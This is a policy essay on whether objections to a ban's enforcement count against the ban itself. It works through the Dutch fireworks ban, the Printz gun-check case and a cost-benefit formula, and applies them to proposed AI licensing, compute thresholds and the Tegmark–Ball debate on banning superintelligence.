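# Judging a Ban Apart from Its Enforcement: AI Licensing and Bans on Training

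## The parts of a ban and the terms used here

A ban, or prohibition, is a rule that nobody may do a given thing, either permanently or until somebody lifts the rule. An enforcement scheme is everything used to make people comply with the rule: the body that enforces it, how that body finds violations, its powers, and the penalties. Opponents of a proposed ban often attack the enforcement scheme, and defenders often answer that a bad scheme is no argument against the ban, since somebody could design a better one. Legislators have long heard this exchange about alcohol, drugs and guns, and they now hear it about artificial intelligence, where proposals range from licences for developers to a halt on building the most capable systems. The defenders' answer is sometimes right and sometimes an evasion. Telling which requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from a small ban.

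Suppose a town bans fireworks to prevent burnt hands and sends inspectors to search garden sheds for them. A resident, who may not own any fireworks, objects to an official going through her shed. So far she has objected only to one way of finding fireworks, not to the aim of the ban. A councillor can answer her objection by proposing that the town stop vans on the approach road instead, if that would work about as well.

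### The parts of a fireworks ban

The Netherlands has had a real ban of this kind since 1 August 2026, and the coming New Year's Eve will be the first under it. The ban has several aims. *Van Weel* (Comiteau, 2026) quotes the justice minister, David van Weel, as wanting "fewer fireworks victims, less violence against aid workers and less destruction".

The *Wet veilige jaarwisseling*, or Safe New Year's Eve Act (Staatsblad, 2026), makes it illegal for people without specialised knowledge to use certain fireworks, own them, or buy them from a shop. It bans ownership even though stored rockets hurt nobody until someone lights them. A plausible reason is that an officer can find a box of rockets in November, but a lit rocket is gone by the time he arrives.

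A ban also has to define which objects it covers. The act takes its definition from a 2013 European Union directive, which sorts fireworks into numbered categories. Categories F2 and F3, which include rockets and firecrackers, are now off limits to consumers. Category F1, which covers sparklers and bang snaps, stays legal. The category appears on the packaging, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Rules on setting off fireworks*, so an inspector can read the label without judging how dangerous the firework is. The label is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the rule is really about. Proxies can be wrong in both directions, since a careful adult with an F2 fountain breaks the law but a child who burns a hand on a sparkler does not.

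Under the fireworks ban, the police deal with illegal producers, traders and large stores, while municipal officers mainly handle small-scale possession and use, according to *Naar een veiliger samenleving* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. The police watch border crossings and check vehicles that smugglers have used before, as Darroch (2026) reports in *Police step up campaign to stop illegal fireworks at New Year*. This is verification, the part of an enforcement scheme that finds out whether people are keeping the rule. Darroch also cites a survey in which nearly 30% of people who regularly let off fireworks still had some from before the ban, and only 4% were willing to hand them in.

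The penalties are fines, at least for small offences. Comiteau gives €250 for setting off fireworks and €100 for possession. But IamExpat's *First new year's eve under Dutch fireworks ban* (2026) cites prosecution guidelines of 3 November, with fines of €225 for each F2 item set off and €150 for possessing up to 25 kilos.

A feasible scheme is one that a government could actually adopt and run, given its technology, money, law and politics. Putting a customs officer on every lane from Belgium would be much stricter, but Comiteau reports that police deployment stays at its previous level this year and that there is no extra money for border checks. Feasibility matters because the councillor's reply to the woman with the shed is only as good as the alternative he can offer her.

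### Three claims that debates run together

People who argue about the Dutch ban may be defending or attacking any of these:

1. Letting off fireworks at New Year is bad.
2. Letting off fireworks at New Year should be illegal.
3. The Safe New Year's Eve Act, as written, should be the law.

Evidence that fireworks are bad is mostly evidence about harm. *Dutch emergency rooms saw spike in fireworks injuries over New Year* (Jacobs, 2026) reports figures from the safety institute VeiligheidNL for the last New Year before the ban. There were 1,239 injuries, 7% more than a year earlier. Hospital emergency visits rose from 367 to 474, and there were 20 amputations, compared with 10 in earlier years. This harm has to be weighed against the pleasure many people take in a national tradition, but neither is evidence of what a law would do.

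That requires knowing how people would behave under a ban and what else might work. Only 7% of the victims wore safety glasses, so a campaign for glasses might save many eyes without forbidding anything. VeiligheidNL's director, Martijntje Bakker, also said that at least four in ten injuries came from fireworks that were legal at the time. The ban affects those injuries most directly, because banning fireworks that were already illegal can add little beyond extra enforcement. Bakker nonetheless thinks a general ban could significantly reduce casualties in the short term, and hopes it will change the custom in the long run. She may well be right, but the injury count alone cannot establish that. Many harmful things, such as lying to a friend, are legal, and hardly anybody wants a law against them.

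A person could agree that fireworks should be illegal and still dispute the act's drafting, financial terms or timing. Retailers get one year's estimated lost profit, plus 15% and a sum for each shop, and IamExpat reports that some consider this too little. If they are right, the government should pay them more, but it does not follow that shops should go on selling rockets. The mayors of 26 municipalities in Limburg, a province bordering Belgium and Germany, raised their own concerns about the new rules before these took effect, according to the Municipality of Heerlen's *26 Mayors in Limburg Anticipate Problems with New Fireworks Rules*.

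Both chambers of the Dutch parliament passed the act in 2025, but according to the ministry's letter, the government had to meet three conditions before the ban could take effect: an effective enforcement plan, detailed rules for exemptions, and fair compensation for the trade. Parliament thus treated whether to ban and how to enforce the ban as separable but not independent questions.

### Pauses, licences, taxes and liability

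A pause, or moratorium, is a ban meant to end at a date or on a stated condition. Public usage is looser. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing AI that far outperforms humans, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Because it has conditions for lifting it, this prohibition is a pause, however long the conditions take to meet, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the same text as a moratorium. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI, is a pause in both title and content. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced development.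 Some American legislators have also used "AI moratorium" for a bar on state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Such a bar pauses the regulation of AI, which is close to the opposite of pausing its development.

This confusion makes debate harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate, who all thought AI dangerous, could not agree on what "pause" meant. Some meant a short pause just before anyone builds dangerous AI, lasting no longer than the lead over rivals allows. Others wanted a halt only until a regulator existed to vet new models, which amounts to a pause followed by licensing, and a few wanted a total stop. One participant, David Manheim, thought many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters had never proposed.

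A licence requirement forbids everyone from doing a given thing without permission from an authority, so it is a ban with a procedure for exceptions. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary grant, reviewable by the courts, of permission to do what statute would otherwise prohibit. It places permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. Specific permits are near the prohibition end, because the activity is illegal until the agency approves a particular applicant. General permits are near the exemption end, because the agency approves a whole class of activity in advance and people may go ahead unless it withdraws the approval. The description "a ban with exceptions" therefore fits specific permits closely but general permits only in a formal sense.

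How much a licence requirement feels like a ban depends on the officials who run it. The Dutch act lets mayors exempt local associations that want to put on a New Year display. IamExpat cites an October survey in which about three-quarters of the country's 342 municipalities said they would grant no exemptions, because they lacked time and enforcement capacity and preferred a clear rule. Associations in three Frisian villages already have exemptions. The same clause therefore works as a ban in one place and as a licence requirement in another. Critics of licensing have long worried about such discretion. The legal scholar Richard Epstein called the permit power a "racket". Biber and Ruhl (2014), in the original *The Permit Power Revisited*, agree that it is vast and ripe for abuse but reject most of the rest of his critique as a caricature.

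Licensing also has the enforcement problems of a ban, because officials still have to find people who act without permission. They have to judge applications as well.

Taxes and liability rules forbid nothing. If the town taxed each rocket at five euros, people could still buy as many as they liked, though the higher price might lead them to buy fewer. Under a liability rule, people could also light rockets, but anyone who burned down a neighbour's roof would have to pay for it. Both need enforcement, though it is different from what a ban needs. A tax collector has to count the rockets sold. A court has to establish whose rocket landed on the roof, and the person responsible has to have enough money to pay. A liability rule is therefore a weak instrument against harms larger than anyone could pay for.

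### The vocabulary of AI rules

A current AI model is, roughly, a very long list of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from what it should be, adjusts all the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the computing power this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which a rule applies.

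In a made-up example with round numbers, a rule sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand chips together do 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they cross the threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. One chip would need more than three thousand years.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Rules need a more precise definition, and participants in the 2023 debate mostly based theirs on training compute. Astral Codex Ten's example is any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system. A fixed threshold in a statute will stop matching the frontier as models improve, unless legislators amend it.

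Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Future of Life Institute's statement describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The United States government now uses the word more broadly. Since an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies are supposed to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term, for the order's purposes, covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which presumably includes software as simple as a spam filter. Proposals to ban superintelligence use the older, narrower meaning.

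Proposed rules on AI usually target large training runs because these are hard to hide. They need many specialised chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can in principle count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take large-scale use of compute to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, and they argue that states could oversee activity on that scale without intruding on smaller users. They divide the verifier's job into checking that the computing developers declare is what they say it is and checking that nobody is running a secret data centre. Dutch police have a similar pair of tasks with fireworks. They supervise authorised village displays and also look for illegal stockpiles, such as the more than 750 kilos they found in a garage in Dinteloord in early November.

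These rules use compute the way the Dutch act uses the category on the packet, though compute probably works less well. A finished model has no label stating how much compute its training used. Training methods also grow more efficient every year, as Astral Codex Ten notes, so a capability that needs a vast training run today may need a modest one later. Baker and colleagues add that even a verifier who is certain that a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations needs a separate analysis to judge whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it.

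Some complaints about enforcement plainly go away when the scheme changes, as the complaint about the shed does once the inspectors move to the road. With others, it is harder to tell. Frans Köhler, who chairs a foundation that represents Dutch fireworks retailers, warns in IamExpat's report that the ban could drive buyers to illegal sellers, whose products nobody checks. Because he speaks for the trade, his claim calls for better evidence, but he may still be right. If he is, would a better enforcement scheme fix the problem, or would it arise under any scheme the Dutch government could run? A substitution test replaces the proposed scheme with the best feasible one and checks whether the objection still holds. It is also unclear whether a better scheme would answer the complaint that a rule on training runs will push developers abroad or underground. The general question is when a sound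 objection to an enforcement scheme also counts against the ban.

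## The argument for judging a ban apart from its enforcement scheme

When the councillor answers the woman with the shed by proposing checks on the approach road, he relies on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It has three premises:

1. Whether to stop an activity and how to stop it turn on different facts.
2. One ban admits many enforcement schemes.
3. Showing that one scheme is bad says nothing about the others.

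He concludes that an objection to an enforcement scheme is not an objection to the ban. In his town, the case for the ban depends on burnt hands and how much people enjoy rockets, while the case for searching sheds depends on how many inspectors he has and what they are likely to find. His critic has ruled out only the searches, and he could still watch the road, pay informants, or announce the rule and trust people to follow it.

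The conclusion is often true, but each premise is too strong. To state the argument more carefully, let V(*s*) be how much better off the town would be with the ban under a feasible enforcement scheme *s* than with the best policy that forbids nothing. The woman may have shown that V(*s*) is negative when *s* is the shed search. To show that the ban is a mistake, she would have to show that V(*s*) is negative for every feasible *s*. The councillor can fairly point out that she has not shown this, but his reply fails if she has a reason that applies to every feasible scheme.

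### Bans that only their results can justify

The first premise is doubtful because some bans are worth having only if they work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* distinguishes instrumentalists, who regard criminal law as an efficient way to reach worthwhile ends, from non-instrumentalists, who regard it as a fitting response in itself to certain kinds of wrong. A non-instrumentalist can support a ban on murder even if the police rarely catch murderers, and hardly anyone thinks poor policing is a reason to legalize murder. But few people think it is wrong in itself to set off fireworks, so there is little reason to ban them if the ban prevents no injuries. Whether to have such a ban therefore depends partly on facts about enforcement.

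This is a good objection, and it means that nobody can fully judge a ban of this sort without some view of how officials would enforce it. But whether the ban is sound is still a separate question from whether a particular enforcement scheme is. The number of hands that rockets burn today does not depend on which scheme the town picks next. The case for the ban also depends on the best enforcement the town could manage, whereas the case for the shed search depends on what the town proposes to do. A resident can therefore consistently think that the inspectors are useless and the ban is sound.

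Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, had already considered the harm done by enforcement in deciding what to punish. In the chapter of his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* that Econlib publishes as *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, he starts from the view that all punishment is an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one. He then lists four cases in which a legislator should not punish. Punishment is groundless if the act does no harm on the whole, inefficacious if the threat cannot prevent the act, unprofitable if punishing does more harm than it prevents, and needless if something less harmful, such as instruction, would work as well.

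A critic who shows that punishment would be groundless has an objection to the ban itself, and no redesign of the enforcement scheme can answer it. Showing that punishment would be ineffective may count against the ban or only against the scheme. One of Bentham's examples is a law that the people it binds have not been told about, a problem a government can fix by publicising the law. Another is a person who faces something worse than the penalty if he obeys, and making the penalty known will not help in that case.

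Bentham's treatment of unprofitable punishment is the most useful part of his work for this question, because he divides the harm of punishing into four kinds: the restraint on people who obey, the fear felt by lawbreakers who may be caught, the suffering of those who are caught, and the distress of everyone connected with them. He says the restraint varies with the nature of the act, while the fear and the suffering vary with the punishment. So the restraint comes from the ban, and a law-abiding family goes without its rockets whether the police watch the sheds or the road. The fear and the suffering come largely from the enforcement scheme, and a town can reduce them by replacing prison with fines.

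He gives no general rule for picking out the unprofitable cases, and thinks a legislator has to examine each offence in turn. He also allows for public anger, which may come from people who object to the ban itself because they think an offender should go unpunished altogether, or from people who object only to the punishment because they think he "ought not to be punished in the way in question".

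A more recent philosopher, Jonathan Schonsheck, objects in *On Criminalization* (1994) to weighing all the considerations for and against a criminal law together. He thinks that people who reason this way overlook things that matter. He recommends a series of filters instead. A legislator asks first whether the state has the moral authority to interfere with the conduct, then whether something less coercive than a criminal statute would work, and then what the practical consequences of criminalizing the conduct would be. Schonsheck applies this procedure to laws on seat belts, motorcycle helmets and drugs.

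Filtering keeps objections to a bad search procedure separate from the question of whether the state may regulate fireworks at all. But it helps the defender of a ban less than he might hope, because a proposal has to pass every filter. Even after showing that the state may forbid rockets and that nothing gentler would work, he still has to deal with the practical consequences. Those depend on the enforcement scheme, so a ban passes the last filter only if some feasible scheme has acceptable consequences.

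### How many schemes there really are

The second premise is trivially true if it counts every scheme that someone could invent, but a government may be able to adopt and run very few of them. Without extra money for Dutch border checks, the only realistic schemes for this New Year's Eve are those that cost about what the police already spend. If only one scheme is feasible, an objection to it is also an objection to the ban.

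The economist Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, complained that much of public policy economics compared an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal. He called this the "nirvana" approach, and thought that economists should compare real institutions with one another. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with a passage that includes his list of the fallacies this approach leads to: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch", and "the people could be different". All three appear in arguments about enforcement. A ban's defender may assume that an untried scheme must be better because the tried one was bad, overlook the inspectors' wages, or expect smugglers to stop voluntarily.

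Critics can make the same mistake of comparing a real thing with an ideal, for example by judging a messy, half-enforced ban against a town where fireworks are legal and nobody gets hurt. The mistake is evidently easy to make, since Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds it in Demsetz's own paper on property rights, published two years before his warning.

Whether an enforcement scheme is feasible also depends partly on what the people arguing about the ban choose to support. An opponent who votes against money for border checks cannot fairly complain that the border is open, and a minister cannot fairly defend a ban by pointing to a better scheme that he has declined to fund. It seems fairest to count a scheme as feasible if the ban's proponents would support it and have a reasonable chance of getting it adopted. Applying this test takes a good deal of judgement,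 and many disagreements about bans are really about which schemes are feasible.

The third premise is the weakest. Showing that one scheme is bad is some evidence against the others. Suppose a town council thinks a fireworks ban is equally likely to be unenforceable there or merely hard to enforce. Every scheme will fail if the ban is unenforceable, and each new scheme has an even chance of working if it is merely hard to enforce. After one failure, the probability that the ban is unenforceable rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After three it is 8/9, and a councillor who proposes a fourth scheme needs to give strong reasons for expecting it to work.

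This calculation assumes that the schemes differ enough for each to have a separate chance of working. If the second and third were nearly the same as the first, they were almost bound to fail once it had, and the probability stays near 2/3. So it matters why the schemes failed. If road checks failed because the vans took another road, the town can watch both roads. If they failed because people already had rockets at home, every scheme that relies on stopping vans will have the same problem, though a scheme for collecting the rockets people already have might not.

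So the argument holds in a weaker form. An objection to one enforcement scheme does not by itself count against the ban, but it does if it applies to every feasible scheme, and past failures can be good evidence that it applies that widely.

### Grave dangers, bad schemes and the burden of proof

A strong case for a ban also doesn't show that its enforcement scheme will work. If fireworks killed a hundred people in the town every New Year, the case for doing something would be overwhelming, but the inspectors would be no better at finding rockets in sheds. A graver danger makes it worth spending more on a scheme only if the scheme reduces the danger, a point that a numerical model can make exact. Some schemes increase the danger, for instance by sending buyers to sellers whose products nobody checks, and a graver danger is a reason to drop those sooner. Supporters of a ban tend to forget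 this when they answer a criticism of their bill by describing the harm again.

Bentham's view that punishment is itself an evil puts the burden of proposing a better enforcement scheme on whoever wants to punish, and this seems right as a starting point. Supporters of a ban eventually have to name a specific scheme, because a legislature cannot enact an unspecified one.

Defenders of a ban need not have a workable enforcement scheme ready from the beginning, however. Once a critic has shown that shed searches are useless, the defender must propose an alternative in enough detail to check, saying who would look, where, with what powers and at what cost. It isn't enough to say that somebody could design a better scheme. A critic who claims that no scheme could work needs a reason that applies to all of them, and finding faults in each new proposal doesn't provide one.

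The Dutch parliament separated the decision to ban fireworks from the work of designing enforcement by making the ban wait for an effective enforcement plan. Parliament could therefore support a ban without pretending that a plan already existed, and the government could not use the ban's popularity to excuse having no plan.

### The substitution test

The substitution test applies the weaker form of the argument to a particular objection. A critic has to identify which feature of the proposed enforcement scheme causes the problem before replacing that scheme with the best feasible one. The result depends on the kind of objection.

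A *scheme-specific* objection disappears. The complaint about inspectors in the shed is scheme-specific if road checks would work about as well.

A *shared* objection applies to every feasible scheme, so it counts against the ban as well. The plainest example is Bentham's cost of restraint, since law-abiding people lose their rockets under any scheme. Such an objection need not be decisive, because the town may decide that the ban is worth a duller New Year.

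An objection to the *definition* is about what the ban covers, such as the complaint that the Dutch act allows sparklers but not fountains. Better inspectors would not help, because they would only enforce the same definition more thoroughly. The definition should be replaced, and the objection counts against the ban itself only if no workable definition would avoid it.

An objection to the *enforcer* is about who holds the power. A resident might accept van checks but object to an officer whose brother sells fireworks, and the town can resolve that by assigning another officer. If she thinks any body strong enough to enforce the ban would abuse its power, replacing the officer won't help, and her objection is a shared one.

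The test is easy to misuse by taking objections one at a time. If someone objects that shed searches are intrusive, a defender of the ban can propose road checks instead. If someone then objects that road checks miss the rockets people have kept at home since before the ban, he can go back to shed searches, which would find them. Each objection seems to apply to only one scheme, but both schemes may be bad. A defender has to choose one scheme and answer all the objections with it, because otherwise he can rebut each criticism separately and still have no acceptable way to enforce his ban.

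A critic can combine these complaints into one objection by arguing that every feasible scheme is either too intrusive or too weak. That claim is stronger than either complaint alone, and it needs evidence about intermediate schemes, such as an amnesty for old stock combined with checks on the road.

### Gun checks and *Printz v. United States*

American gun law has a case in which the substitution took place. The Gun Control Act of 1968 forbids the sale of firearms to convicted felons, fugitives and unlawful drug users, among others. The Brady Act of 1993 added a way to check whether a buyer belonged to one of these groups. It required a national computer system for instant checks by the end of November 1998. Until then, in states without a suitable system of their own, a dealer had to notify the chief local law enforcement officer of a proposed handgun sale and usually wait five business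 days. The officer had to make "a reasonable effort" to discover whether the sale was legal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. They objected to the choice of enforcer, arguing that Congress had pressed them into federal service.

The Supreme Court agreed with the sheriffs in 1997 by five votes to four, in opinions that FindLaw reproduces. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the federal government may not order state officers to administer a federal programme. The government had argued that the act served very important purposes, that local officers could run the checks most efficiently for the time being, and that the burden on them was small. Scalia held that the Court did not need to weigh burdens against benefits, because such an order is incompatible with the constitutional position of the states. The importance of keeping guns from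 felons therefore could not make this method constitutional. The ban on sales to felons remained in force, but the Court did not endorse it, since the sheriffs had not challenged it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence that comes close to a substitution test. She wrote that the ruling did not end the Brady Act's objectives. Local officers could keep checking voluntarily, Congress could pay states for the checks under contract, and the disputed duties were due to expire in 1998 anyway.

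Courts also face a more formal version of this question, called severability, when they strike down part of a law and must decide whether the rest stands. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had earlier struck down the same duties on local officers and held that the dealers' duties and the five-day wait could stand without them. The Supreme Court declined to rule on whether they could, because no dealer or buyer was a party to the case.

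Judging by the number of blocked sales, the replacement schemes seem to have worked. *Presale Handgun Checks, the Brady Interim Period, 1994-98* (Manson, Gilliard and Lauver, 1999) reports that most of the chief officers whom the ruling had released went on checking voluntarily, although some smaller agencies stopped. Officials across the country rejected about 69,000 handgun applications in 1997 and about 70,000 in the first eleven months of 1998. These totals somewhat overstate the effect of the voluntary scheme, because by late 1998 more than half the states were using systems of their own, which the ruling did not affect. Only about 29,000 of that year's rejections came from the 23 states still under the interim rules. Some rejected buyers may also have found guns elsewhere. On 30 November 1998 the national system took over, and it covered rifles and shotguns too. In its first month the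 FBI ran about 507,000 checks and state agencies ran another 386,000.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, warned that if Congress could not call on local officers, it would have a reason to create "vast national bureaucracies". Replacing the enforcer met the sheriffs' objection, but it also gave the federal government a larger part in policing gun sales, which some people who cheered the ruling must have disliked. The substitution was also unusually easy because Congress had ordered the replacement in the same act. Most defenders of a ban can't point to a replacement already required by law.

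### A prohibition with no mechanism

At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but names no agency, compute threshold, penalty or treaty. A critic who wants to object to its enforcement therefore has to supply the scheme himself.

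Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated a ban on superintelligence in November 2025 with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In the transcript, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball begins by arguing that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence. He thought that definition would end up covering systems that people want. As an example, he described an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030, without the dangers that worry Tegmark.

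He also doubted that anyone could safely meet the condition for lifting the ban. To find out whether a superintelligence is safe, he argued, researchers have to build at least large parts of one. If nobody is allowed to do that, nobody finds out, and if only a specially sanctioned group is allowed to, that group has a monopoly. This objection is more serious than the one about definitions because, as in the choice between sheds and roads, avoiding either problem creates the other.

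Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead specify the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would have to show an "FDA for AI" that their systems would not cause these harms. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Ball remarked that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. Tegmark agreed and said it was very much inspired by other technologies.

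Tegmark's reply deals with the definition and weakens the point about monopoly, since any company could apply. If no company could make its case, the effect would also be much the same as a ban. But a safety regulator would have no reason to ask whether the public wants superintelligence, which is half of the statement's condition. Tegmark also spoke mostly of what companies should prove before launching a system, whereas the statement concerns developing one. Anyone who fears that a superintelligence could escape its developers before they sell it would want the approval to come earlier. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear reactors suits the statement better than his comparison with drugs, because he said that reactor builders must calculate the risk of a meltdown to get permission to start building.

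The two then argued about the FDA. Ball said that its large trials rest on the outdated assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, and that entrenched interests now make the system hard to change. Tegmark asked whether he would close the FDA. Ball said no, though he thought it needed deep reform, and Tegmark concluded that they agreed. This is an everyday form of the separation argument, and Tegmark was right that a regulator's faults don't justify having no regulator.

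But Ball was objecting to more than the FDA. He thinks any system requiring advance approval writes its founders' assumptions into law, and that industries threatened by AI would use such a system to block the technology. If he is right, the objection applies to the FDA and AI licensing alike. One agency's history is weak evidence for such a general claim, but Ball did explain how the problem arises, and asking whether he would close the FDA does not answer that explanation. He also insisted that every such system must meet a high burden of proof.

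Ball came close to applying the substitution test to his own objection. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted publicly on every frontier model, and only on whether the model was likely to take over the world. He said he would not support such a law but would not worry about its results. By contrast, he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, asked about jobs and danger in general, might well block a model that was good for the world. Much of his objection therefore goes away when the enforcer is different and the question is narrower. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

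They still disagreed about whether this was feasible. Ball doubted that a regulator with such a narrow task would keep to it in a democracy, where many groups have grievances against AI. Evidence on how often regulators have kept to narrow mandates might settle this, but a better draft would not.

Tegmark defended the statement's vagueness as "not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to the campaign for laws against child pornography, in which people broadly agreed that there should be a law before experts settled the details. This is a reasonable account of what a petition is for, but it means that the signatures are not evidence of support for an FDA for AI or any other scheme. Ball noted in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself, which was fair, since Tegmark had mostly defended licensing.

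Shapira thought the whole dispute came down to how likely each man considered a catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% without something like an FDA for AI. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, another podcast's edition of the debate. A gap that wide would explain much of the disagreement, but people who share Tegmark's fears can still dislike his scheme. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, puts the chance of doom at 1% or more and signed the statement. He told his listeners that he does not love the idea of an FDA-like regulator for AI, but might reluctantly accept one if it were the best option available. He also conceded that, if supporters of the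 statement keep using the FDA as their model, Ball is probably right that turning it into effective policy will be hard.

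## How enforcement changes the value of a ban

A council may think that fireworks are harmful and that its shed searches are clumsy, and still have to decide whether the ban is worth having. That depends on how large the harm is compared with the clumsiness, so it helps to put numbers on both. A simple formula for the value of a ban under an enforcement scheme *s* is

V(*s*) = *q*(*H* − *B*) − *C* − *D*

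*H* is the harm the activity would do in a year if it stayed legal, and *B* is the benefit people would get from it. Both assume the best policy that forbids nothing, so in the fireworks town they are the burns and the fun that would remain after a safety-glasses campaign. *q* is the share of the activity that the scheme prevents, from 0 to 1. *C* is the burden of the scheme, including wage costs, intrusion into people's homes, and penalties for people who did nothing wrong. *D* is the extra harm from activity that people move or hide, such as the poisonings from bootleg liquor under American Prohibition.

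*q* multiplies both *H* and *B* because a rocket that nobody lights causes neither burns nor pleasure. The formula therefore already includes Bentham's loss from restraint, and a critic who adds that loss to *C* counts it twice.

The economist Gary Becker used a more general version of this sum in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968. He adds the net damage from offences to the cost of catching and punishing offenders, and looks for the enforcement that minimizes the total. He too subtracts the offenders' gains from the harm they do. Some readers will object to counting a thief's enjoyment as a benefit, but the objection is weaker for fireworks, which were an ordinary pleasure until the law changed. Becker also treats a fine as costing society almost nothing, because somebody else receives the money, whereas a prison sentence costs society more than it costs the prisoner.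 In the United States in the mid-1960s, the cost per case ranged from $0.38 a day for an adult on probation to $11 a day for a juvenile in detention. Two schemes that catch the same people can therefore differ substantially in *C*.

Suppose that fireworks in the town do 100 of harm and bring 40 of benefit, in thousands of euros. The council is considering two schemes:

| Scheme | *q* | *C* | *D* | Value of the ban |
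|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1, shed searches | 0.3 | 25 | 5 | 0.3 × 60 − 30 = −12 |
| Scheme 2, road checks | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 0.8 × 60 − 25 = +23 |

The ban is a mistake with shed searches and a success with road checks, although the fireworks are equally harmful in both cases.

A scheme breaks even when *q*(*H* − *B*) equals *C* + *D*. For the shed searches, that means a *q* of 30/60, or 0.5, so the inspectors would have to prevent half the fireworks in town to leave people no worse off than without a ban. This calculation favors the searches, because it assumes that inspectors could prevent more without raising *C* or *D*. The road checks break even at about 0.42, so the ban would still be worth having even if the council's estimate of 0.8 were much too high.

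The town shouldn't aim for a *q* of 1 either. Going from 0.8 to 1 would gain at most 0.2 × 60 = 12, so stopping the last fifth of the rockets isn't worthwhile if it costs 13. Becker asks more generally how many offences a society should permit and "how many offenders should go unpunished". Some people will always break a ban, but that is a reason to reject it only if so many break it that *q* falls below break-even.

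### When a bad scheme counts against the ban

If an activity does less harm than good, no scheme for enforcing a ban on it helps. If fireworks did only 30 of harm and still brought 40 of benefit, both schemes in the table would be worth −33. The road checks cost less than the searches, but they also stop more fireworks, which the town would be better off having. Improving the enforcement of such a ban can therefore make things worse.

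If the activity does more harm than good and at least one feasible enforcement scheme has a positive value, as the road checks do in the table, criticisms of the other schemes don't defeat the case for the ban.

If every feasible scheme has a negative value, the ban isn't worth adopting, even though the activity is harmful. Suppose a dozen small roads lead into the town, too many for the police to watch, so road checks aren't feasible. The council could hire more inspectors for the sheds, which might raise *q* to 0.6 and *C* to 35. The ban would then be worth 36 − 40 = −4. The council would have no scheme worth its cost, even if everyone agreed that the town would be happier without rockets.

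The formula also shows how much a critic has to prove. A shared objection lowers the value of every feasible scheme. Suppose any ban would send some buyers to dangerous illegal rockets. If this added 10 to *D*, the value of the road checks would fall from +23 to +13, and the town should keep its ban. If it added 25, the value would fall to −2, and the town should lift the ban. A critic therefore needs evidence of how large the problem is, as well as a reason to think that no scheme avoids it. The most any ban could achieve in this town is 60, so an objection that puts *C* + *D* above 60 under every scheme would rule out even a ban that works perfectly.

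Supporters of a scheme are sometimes right to answer doubts about it by stressing the danger. If fireworks did 200 of harm and nothing else changed, the shed searches would be worth 0.3 × 160 − 30 = +18. But *D* usually grows with the danger too, because the rockets people hide are the same dangerous rockets. Suppose people who fear inspectors keep rockets in damp attics and light them in a hurry, and this always adds harm equal to 35% of *H*. The searches are then worth −42 when *H* is 100 and −47 when *H* is 200. Each extra unit of danger adds 0.3 to the value of the searches through the rockets they stop, and subtracts 0.35 through the rockets they make more dangerous.

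### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all fireworks alike, but the people who obey a ban may be the careful ones. If the 30% of fireworks that the searches stop account for 30% of the fun but only 10% of the harm, preventing them is worth 10 − 12 = −2 before enforcement costs, compared with 18 in the table. Becker, by contrast, thinks it plausible that, as offences increase, each additional one eventually does more harm and brings the offender less gain. A small cut in offences would then remove more than its share of the harm, as it might if an emergency room were overflowing on New Year's night. Which assumption is closer to the truth varies from ban to ban. An average is a particularly poor guide where one violator could do most of the harm.

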